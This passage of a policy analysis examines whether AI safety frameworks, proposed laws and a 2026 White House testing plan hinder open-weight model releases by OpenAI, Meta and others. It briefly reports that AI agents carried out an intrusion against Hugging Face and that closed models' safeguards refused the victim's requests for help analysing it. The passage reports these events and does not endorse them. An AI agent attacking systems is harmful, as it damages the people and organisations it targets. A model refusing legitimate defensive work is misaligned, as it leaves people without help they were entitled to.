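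Given the safeguards available in 2025, OpenAI should therefore have kept a High model closed or published a weaker version. Wallace and colleagues do not state this rule. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues. They call for ways to stop users from training models for harmful tasks, and for better defences against the harms themselves.

OpenAI's best closed models have since gone well past that level. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the rating required stronger safeguards. It is hard to see how the company could publish such a model's weights without abandoning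 the reasoning it used for gpt-oss.

A smaller open model might still stay below High, so OpenAI could publish a successor to gpt-oss without changing its standards. Between 22 September and 4 November 2026, OpenAI listed several new GPT-6 models among its releases, but no open-weight model. Six weeks is too short a period to reveal a policy, and OpenAI may have commercial reasons for keeping those models closed.

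### Meta's first framework

Meta (2025) adopted its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, after signing a set of international safety commitments the year before. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it assigns models to three levels:

- **Critical:** The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could lead to a catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops development.
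- **High:** The model would help significantly with such a scenario without making it possible. Meta does not release the model unless it can reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Moderate:** The model would not help significantly. Meta can release it.

These levels apply to both open and closed models, but Meta considers how it plans to release a model when assessing it and choosing safeguards. If Meta could reduce a model's risk to moderate only by filtering its own chatbot, it could offer the chatbot but not release the weights. The framework can therefore prevent an open release even though it has no rule against openness.

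Other parts of Meta's framework favour open release. Meta wrote that it intended to continue publishing models and that openness lets outsiders check its assessments. It considered only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools, which is close to a test of marginal risk.

Meta also admitted that nobody could yet reliably quantify how much a model helps an attacker. Experts would advise on this, and senior managers would approve the final assessment. Because so much depended on judgement, managers could probably have defended either releasing or withholding a borderline model.

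### Meta keeps some models closed

Five months later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the risks of "superintelligence" (AI that surpasses people) might require the company to be selective about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). AI Frontiers interpreted this as a sign that Meta might put its most capable future models behind paywalls.

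Meta had also delayed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and never published the weights. The evidence suggests that the reason was poor performance. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, called the model an "epic fail". *Life After Llama* reports that critics had also alleged that Meta's training data for Llama 4 contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta then reorganised its AI work, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It would have had less reason to make these changes if it had been satisfied with the model but worried about misuse.

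Wang's new laboratory launched its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would also include open models. Meta priced the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, below competitors' similar models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Zuckerberg presented the low price as an attack on competitors' high profit margins, and that Meta could subsidise its models with advertising revenue. A company trying to win customers for its own service has a reason not to give other hosts the same model.

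Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from a larger Muse model and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published an essay the same day calling for the removal of "hurdles" that made it harder for American open models to compete. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which it uses at a time. Its licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

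Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Wang said that Meta generally did not open its most advanced technology for reasons of "security and performance", as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* put it, drawing on a Bloomberg report.

### Safety and commercial explanations

The best evidence that safety affects Meta's decisions is what its leaders have said. Zuckerberg raised the issue more than eight months before Muse Spark appeared, so he didn't invent it just to justify that launch. Wang named security as a reason for a decision the company had just made. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people could download it, which suggests that the company treats open releases differently.

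Meta's pattern of releases is weak evidence about whether safety or commercial concerns drive its decisions. A company that feared misuse would publish its weaker models and keep the strongest one closed, but so would a company that wanted to sell its best model and use the others to attract developers. The timing of Muse Spark Open, which came out six months after the first closed Muse Spark, is equally ambiguous. In those six months Meta had added safety training, but it had also launched Muse Wonder, so releasing Muse Spark openly no longer meant giving away its best product.

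Meta's return to open weights also served purposes unrelated to safety. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) describes Zuckerberg's essay as an attempt to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* adds that AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia helped optimise Muse Glimmer for their hardware, and that the essay included policy recommendations for the American government. Open models could win Meta allies among hardware companies and in Washington while the company sold a stronger closed model.

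Poor performance is the most convincing explanation for why Meta didn't release Behemoth, and business aims probably explain the closed launch of Muse Spark. The case for a safety explanation is strongest for Muse Wonder, though Wang also gave another reason. Meta could strengthen that case by publishing an assessment that rated Muse Wonder acceptable as a monitored service but too dangerous to release for download.

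### Does precaution keep open models behind the frontier?

AI Frontiers published its commentary in August 2025, just after OpenAI released gpt-oss and as Meta seemed to be retreating from openness. It argues that the two companies had tacitly agreed to release open-weight models only when they were weaker than the best closed ones. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than closed models, including GPT-5, which the company launched two days later. In the commentary's view, uncertainty about new capabilities had become a standing reason to keep the strongest models closed.

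The commentary acknowledges that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, and that closed developers' controls measurably reduce risk. But it argues that developers don't have to prevent every harm alone, because others can help, such as banks that block suspicious payments and synthetic DNA companies that check their customers. It cites the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which found experts divided or uncertain about several of the gravest risks. The commentary recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only on strong evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost.

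It warns that the alternative is "digital feudalism", where people who depend on AI must rent it from a handful of companies. They could not inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it freely to their work, or use it without trusting its owner with their data. By then, developers had used open weights to make and share more than 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The strongest argument against a default of permission is that a company cannot recall released weights. If developers must publish a model unless there is strong evidence of danger, that evidence may emerge only after the weights have spread. Releasing the model first as a closed service gives developers time to see how people misuse it and defenders time to prepare. Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps also applies, because a default that considers each model separately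 could permit every step.

The evidence has also changed since 2025. According to the commentary, even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is much harder to defend for a model like Astra, although its abilities could also help defenders, and they are not enough on their own to show which side gains more.

This reply supports a delay, but it doesn't justify keeping every open model permanently behind closed ones. If months of closed use reveal no serious problem, the case for withholding the weights weakens. The commentary and its critics also agree more on procedure than their language suggests. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decisions. OpenAI did a fair amount of this voluntarily for gpt-oss.

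The commentary probably overstates how much precaution explains why companies keep models closed. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so that threshold did not prevent it from publishing the weights, though it would have needed to test a maliciously fine-tuned version first, and o3 would have advanced open models further than gpt-oss did. But OpenAI was also selling access to o3, which is reason enough to keep a model closed. AI Frontiers concedes that frontier models may become so expensive that only companies with other profitable businesses can afford to give them away.

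### When a voluntary framework becomes a barrier

Company policies can meet the three conditions for a de facto barrier, and OpenAI's second postponement of gpt-oss comes close. Altman said at the time that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because nobody could recall the weights once they were released. Meanwhile, the company went ahead with ChatGPT Agent, which it considered more dangerous in biology but could control. Altman did not mention the Preparedness Framework in his announcement, but Wallace and colleagues used the framework's High level as their standard.

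This was at most a small barrier. It lasted about three weeks and gave OpenAI useful information about the model. Filtering biology data doesn't seem to have weakened the released model, since gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

Meta's decisions do not meet the test as clearly. Behemoth fails on causation because poor performance explains its disappearance better than the framework does. Muse Spark was available only as a closed model for six months, but little evidence connects this to a safety threshold. Muse Wonder meets the first and third conditions, since Meta launched it as a closed model and withheld the weights. It would meet the second if the framework, rather than the wish to sell access, stopped Meta from publishing them.

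A company can also remove a barrier it has set for itself. Meta has already rewritten its framework, though not entirely in favour of openness. In the first version, the criterion was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In the second, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, Meta's model may not uniquely enable anything, but it could still contribute substantially. The new wording makes it harder for Meta to justify a release by pointing to what others have released.

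### When the law enforces the framework

Under a voluntary framework, managers who want to publish a model can make an exception and accept some criticism. Once a law such as SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, the same exception can lead to a fine. The company's lawyers will then read the framework differently, even if its author and contents are unchanged.

They will pay particular attention to promises about safeguards. The second version of Meta's framework allows the company to deploy a dangerous model once it has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. Meta says the same standards apply whether a model is open, closed or available through controlled access. Meta could validate a monitoring system for a closed model, but an open one would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody has yet demonstrated on a frontier model. A legal duty to keep this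 promise could therefore block an open release of a model while allowing a closed one.

The duty has less effect where a framework relies on judgement. A state attorney general would struggle to prove that a model Meta rated moderate should have been rated high, since Meta has said that no reliable measure exists. It would be easier to prove that the company had skipped a step, such as publishing a report it had promised.

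The release of Muse Spark Open shows how much the wording of such a promise can matter. The second version of the framework commits Meta to publishing a preparedness report for each open or closed frontier release "in a timely manner", and to updating it promptly when a closed model becomes open. When Meta published the weights, it put detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow soon, which probably counts as timely. If Meta had promised a full report before every open release, it would have had to delay the weights or break the promise. Legal enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to prefer looser promises, which are less likely to hold back open models but leave the public less informed about what a company will do.

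SB 53 may not yet have applied to Muse Spark Open. By the rough calculation used for Llama 4, a model that uses 42 billion parameters at a time would reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 400 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. The calculation leaves out some of the later training that modern models receive, so the actual amount of computation could be considerably higher. But if Muse Spark Open stayed below the threshold, Meta was following its framework by choice.

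## Pre-release testing in the United States in 2026

A company that tests its own models also decides what to do about the results. In 2026, the Trump administration set up a programme for the government to test some models too. The administration sped up this work after April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws and strictly limited access to it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

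### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials and using classified tests of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

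If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and their early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the public may wait longer than a month. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

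Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the order does not require anyone to take part. It does not authorise a mandatory licence or prior approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Publication would include posting weights online, although the order does not mention open weights. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

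### Which models were exempt

White House staff presented the framework to companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part. The administration did not plan to publish the document, so the public knows about it only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

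Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios's sources saw no clear definition of the last two conditions. They also described a clause under which nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release.

News organisations agreed that open models were exempt but disagreed about which countries' models the exemption covered. Ramkumar (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applied to open models made by American companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Xinhua gave the same account. The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models. Dahlkamp and colleagues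 and Axios did not mention a country.

These accounts are compatible if the definition of a covered model requires it to be closed, because that excludes every open model, wherever it comes from. The journalists may have emphasised different consequences of that definition. Nobody outside the meetings can check this without the text. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the text, according to the Daily Signal report *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

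The difference matters less than it seems for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer their models anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer calls the framework a way for the government and developers to cooperate before release. He expects the government to deal with Chinese models separately, by restricting access to them or limiting government purchases. Officials had already considered several such measures, including one that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a measure could restrict open models far more than the testing framework does.

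### The reported reconsideration

The exemption was in doubt within a day. On 5 August, Mitchell reported that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Coverage would then depend on what a model can do, whether or not its weights are public.

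As far as public reports show, the White House had not made this change by December 2026. Its attention had moved to the voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, those companies agreed at a December meeting to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement that Reuters summarised did not address open weights. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027.

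The exemption therefore appears to stand, but it gives developers little security. Because the framework is unpublished, the administration could change it without telling anyone outside the discussions. A company that starts training an open model now cannot know whether the government will want to test it before release, or what level of capability would prompt a test.

### Why the delay falls on closed models

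Under the August framework, review delays closed models rather than open ones, which is the opposite of what critics of safety rules usually predict.

Companies also lose some control over their work during the review. Axios reported that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to include the company's own staff. If so, the review could set back even a company in no hurry to launch, since AI companies use unreleased models in their research.

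Companies can refuse the review, but executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing it would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in a comment that Nolan quotes. The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, so the phrase overstates what the order does, but it reasonably describes how the arrangement may feel to a company that sells to the government. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials were still finishing the framework, so the programme may have delayed a closed release before it began.

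The framework is therefore not a de facto barrier to open release, but it could put open developers at a disadvantage with customers. Some people in the industry told Nolan that buyers might prefer government-reviewed closed models, and companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit theirs. The June order adds to this worry because it directs officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If only closed models can be covered, that part of the programme will promote closed products.

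Letting open developers volunteer for the same review would remove most of this disadvantage. It would also make it awkward for them to refuse, as it is for closed developers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Ramkumar, possibly describing the same episode, writes that two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model were shut down. By December, Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable.

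Anthropic could cut off foreign users and later restore their access because they reached the model through services the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad would have kept their copies.

The August framework nevertheless applies the check only to models that the government can still have withdrawn, not to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

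The best defence of this choice is that open models have been weaker. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that holds, reviewing closed models first gives the kind of early warning the NTIA wanted. But the same estimate was six to ten months in 2025. The defence weakens as the gap closes, and it fails for an open model that leads in some dangerous capability. The change that WIRED reported would deal with that case.

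The Fable episode also supports the case for open weights. Kahn mentions a Financial Times report that the British government, partly because of the June restriction, was assessing the damage to consumers and businesses if they lost access to leading American models. A British hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it. A government's ability to withdraw a model is a safeguard for officials worried about misuse, but it also puts customers who depend on the model at risk.

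### Does the exemption reward open release?

An exemption from a month-long review is usually worth much less than the revenue a company gives up by publishing its best model. If a company expects a new closed model to earn $6 billion evenly over its first year, a 30-day delay costs it at most about $490 million, or 8% of that revenue. The loss is probably smaller, because customers will keep paying for the previous model during the delay. Publishing the weights avoids the delay but lets other companies host the model more cheaply, so it makes financial sense only if the company would lose less than about 8% of its first-year revenue to them.

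OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly lose more by opening their models than by accepting the penalty for staying closed. In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, a company facing a small penalty likewise accepts it and keeps its model closed.

The exemption might matter to a company that earns most of its money from something other than selling access to models, such as Meta or Nvidia. But Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, since they possibly weren't state-of-the-art. If the sources were right, Meta gained nothing from the exemption when it published Muse Spark Open in October, so that release is not evidence that the policy worked. The exemption can change a release decision only for a developer that has one of the world's strongest models and little need to sell access to it. In August 2026, no American company clearly met both conditions.

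Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". They gain relative to the American companies that have to wait, but most of that advantage comes from the review of closed models rather than from the exemption, since a voluntary programme without the exemption would not have delayed Chinese developers either.

### Anthropic's case for mandatory testing

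In June, Anthropic proposed stricter rules that would give the government legal authority to block the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase for repeated violations.

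In an essay published the same day, Amodei limited the blocking power to four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would carry out the tests. He also wanted safeguards against officials using the power arbitrarily or to favour particular companies.

The rules would apply to a model that meets both of these conditions:

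- The developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations.
- The developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU's. The financial condition exempts small companies, however large their models. For example, a start-up that spent $150 million on a training run and earned $40 million a year from hosting would have no duties if its other research costs were modest.

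The condition on research spending removes an advantage that open developers have under California's SB 53. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, publishes its models, and has $200 million in revenue, all from hosting. It would fall below California's revenue threshold but be fully subject to Anthropic's proposed rule. For a company that gives its models away, research spending is a better sign than sales of whether it can afford safety work, so the condition is sensible if the aim is to find companies that can. The rule would also reach well-funded open developers before they have much income.

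The power to block is the part that matters most for open release. Unlike a licensing requirement, it would let a company deploy a model unless the government objected, but for an open model the objection would have to come before the weights were public. A cautious official would have the same reason as a licensing agency to block open-weight releases more often than models offered as monitored services.

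In late July, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei responded to accusations that he wanted to ban open weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal.

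Amodei wanted three other measures: tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against the large-scale copying of American models through distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not want to assume that open models were more dangerous. The tests should determine that, he wrote, and developers might make open models safer with methods such as the modular training that Roland and colleagues tried.

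An open model might pass tests that its critics expect it to fail, but test results cannot determine how much danger is acceptable. Amodei's position applies the same procedure to open and closed models but leaves officials to decide how much danger to accept, which is the decision open developers fear most.

He also conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

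### The letter on open weights

Amodei was responding partly to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter associated with Jensen Huang and dated 24 July, shortly after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. More than two hundred organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed a little later, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

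The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI to organisations that cannot train a model, keep prices down, and prevent customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they don't think this justifies a ban, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

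An attack on Hugging Face in July supports part of this argument. Safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the intrusion, according to the Manhattan Institute. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own servers. The attackers were OpenAI's AI agents, so closed access neither prevented the attack nor helped the victim. A programme giving vetted defenders fuller access to closed models might have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack, but the company would have needed that access beforehand.

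One incident does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Amodei thought it at least as likely that they help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. An attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and maintainers fix them. That comparison works well for users who want a safer model, but less well for attackers, who have no reason to install a fix and can keep using an old copy.

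Both sides oppose a ban and want targeted measures against unlawful distillation. The letter's signatories ask the government to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms", but they don't explicitly reject testing before release, so a company could sign the letter and also support a testing law.

OpenAI took roughly that position. It signed the letter, has published gpt-oss, and describes open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. A spokesperson wanted a framework to let the government evaluate new models quickly and manage risks. Axios reported that OpenAI was also warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and had not explained how openness would work under its framework. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the framework would delay open releases, and OpenAI's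 signature on the letter is weak evidence that it would not delay them.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would license the organisations that assess AI companies, is a candidate for such a framework. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes duties that depend on what a system can do, including published information, plans for severe risks, incident reports and independent review. The draft package from which the bill came would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Open developers would then have one set of rules to follow, but a mistake in those rules would affect them nationwide. By 17 September, no bill from the package had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its authors, hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the House might vote on a combined bill in December.

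### The capture argument

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Kahn summarises the accusation as a claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. The argument has four steps:

1. A testing law raises the costs of companies that compete with the law's advocates.
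2. Open developers bear a larger burden than closed ones.
3. The closed companies that asked for the law gain from this.
4. The law therefore works as a barrier to open release.

Sacks predicts that a regulator, which he compares to the state offices that issue driving licences, would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, mainly by exempting companies below certain levels of revenue or training cost. The June thresholds would exempt small companies, as he says. They would cover Anthropic, which would have to pay for tests and wait in the same queue, but they would also raise costs for large competitors with open models, such as Meta.

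Kahn argues that rules can favour big firms somewhat without ending competition. Restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example counters the claim that all regulation leads to monopoly, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI. Only a handful of companies can train the strongest models, so losing one or two would matter far more than losing a few restaurants.

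Fixed costs, tests of fine-tuned versions and cautious reviewers can all burden open releases more than closed ones. Amodei writes that guardrails are very hard to apply to open weights, so he can't easily deny that some open models would fail where closed ones pass. His better reply is that those open models would fail because they are more dangerous. Whether that was true would depend on the regulator's standard, which his proposal largely leaves to be decided later.

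Axios notes that closed companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, so a law that kept such models off the American market would be worth a lot to companies selling access to their own. The law would also have downsides for these companies, including the risk that a regulator blocks their models. Regulation can also favor open models. The August framework applied its review to closed companies and exempted open models, and The Straits Times described the exemption as a setback for Amodei.

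Even if the first three steps of the capture argument are right, it does not automatically follow that a law that benefits open developers' competitors is a barrier to open releases. A law can cost open developers more and benefit their competitors without stopping any release, because the added cost may be too small to change anyone's plans. Testing would be a minor expense for Meta, for example. A regulator's refusal would stop a release, but the argument then depends on how often regulators would refuse safe models, which nobody can observe before a law exists. As of December 2026, no federal law required these tests, so the capture argument was a prediction about the effects of mandatory testing.

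The prediction is most convincing where companies help run the regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to The Straits Times, it would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. If closed developers supplied most of its members, they would judge the releases of their open competitors. Reserving seats for open developers, or leaving decisions to officials without a stake in the market, would reduce this conflict of interest.

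Sacks also argues that testing would put the United States at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same rules. This is a stronger objection to Anthropic's proposal than the accusation of capture because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. A law that delayed American open models while Chinese ones stayed online would leave much of the risk and give developers a reason to build on the Chinese models. Amodei's answer depends on an international agreement that does not yet exist.

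### Motive and effect

Much of the argument has been about Amodei's motives. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Kahn reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly denied it himself. A second-hand remark is poor evidence of a motive, and even a recording of it would not show what the June proposals would do.

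Whether a rule excludes a company's competitors depends on whom the rule covers, what standard a model has to meet, who decides, and how long the decision takes, not on why the company proposed it. The company's motive matters mainly as a reason to read these provisions carefully, particularly where a proposal leaves details to be settled later by people the company may be able to influence.

On the other side, Nvidia profits from open models by selling chips, and several signatories of the July letter profit by hosting them. Mitchell reports that Huang met Trump, Bessent and the commerce secretary in the week before officials announced the exemption, though that does not show that he obtained it. But if lobbying by an interested company is grounds for suspicion, an exemption deserves the same scrutiny as a testing duty.

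Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He also opened an investigation into leading AI companies under existing consumer-protection law. Enforcing existing law against companies that cause harm avoids new rules that might favour them, but it mostly works after the harm has occurred.

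### Two proposed ways out

Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that companies using this protection be required in return to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk evaluations.

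The think tank's main complaint is that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them and choose Chinese models. A release schedule would help. It would also change the role of safety testing, which normally can only delay or prevent an open release, because a model that passed would have to be released under the schedule.

Under the plan, however, a company that wants to keep its model closed would benefit if the evaluators found the model too dangerous to publish. The evaluators would therefore need to be independent of the company and able to reject its claims whether they overstate or understate the risk. Congress would also have to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule by releasing models that nobody wants. The think tank admits that a suitable model must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish,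 and no threat to its developer's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. Companies might also decide that antitrust protection is not worth the plan's obligations and decline the trade.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is much less demanding. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026 as H.R. 10152. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) gives its purpose as directing the commerce secretary "to support the adoption and use" of American open models. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would identify barriers to these models, work with American companies to address them, and develop policies to help them compete. Only models from a US person qualify, and models from covered nations or entities they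 control are excluded.

The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, and risks to personal data, supply chains and national security. It would publish the results and compare the models' cost, performance and adoption with those of American open models. The sponsor's description includes no exemption from safety rules for developers of open models and no requirement that they test their models.

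The bill could still produce useful evidence, because it would require the government to look for barriers and report on them. But its wording may be too narrow to cover releases that safety rules prevented. The sponsor describes barriers to the adoption and use of American models, and nobody can adopt an open-weight model that was never released. To find these cases, the department would have to ask companies about releases they abandoned as well as models they published.

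A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on 1 September 2026, five days after Evans introduced it. It still needed approval from the full committee, the House and the Senate.

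## What the cases show when compared

The table compares how the main laws, proposals and company policies treat open-weight models. The last column applies the three conditions for a de facto barrier: an open release suffered, the rule caused this, and a comparable closed release did not suffer in the same way. "Shown" means the evidence supports all three. "Plausible" means an open release suffered and the rule is a credible cause, but something else could explain it. "Not shown" means no good evidence links the rule to an affected release, in some cases because the rule never took effect.

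| Rule | Trigger | Does any duty presuppose control after release? | Who answers for modified models | Exemption for open models | What happened to open releases | Barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models, or high-risk uses | Possibly, through export controls | Not specified | None | Meta kept publishing Llama models | Not shown |
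| Federal testing bill, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | No | Anyone who "substantially modifies" a model | None | No known change | Not shown |
| SB 1047, final text | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Only for copies the developer controls | Original developer, unless the modifier exceeds 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | None | Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold; Newsom vetoed the bill | Not shown |
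| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Possibly, through the Code's recall duty | The modifier, above a third of the original compute | From some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | Some Meta and Tencent licences exclude the EU | Not shown |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Usually nobody, expressly | None | Meta and Amazon published large models; two of the laws start in 2027 | Not shown |
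| OpenAI's framework | "High" capability | In practice, for models rated High | OpenAI tests fine-tuned versions before release | None | gpt-oss came out about three weeks late | Plausible |
| Meta's framework | Assessed risk of catastrophe | In practice, if safeguards rely on monitoring | Meta considers the form of release in its assessment | None | Muse Wonder stayed closed | Plausible |
| White House testing plan, August 2026 | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | No | Unknown, as the text is unpublished | Complete | Open releases needed no review | Not shown |

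OpenAI's case comes closest to showing that a safety framework acted as a barrier to an open-weight release, but the company might have run the same safety tests on gpt-oss without the framework. The evidence about Meta is weaker, because the company also gave performance as a reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

The licences that exclude the EU count as "not shown" because data-protection law is a likelier cause than the AI Act.

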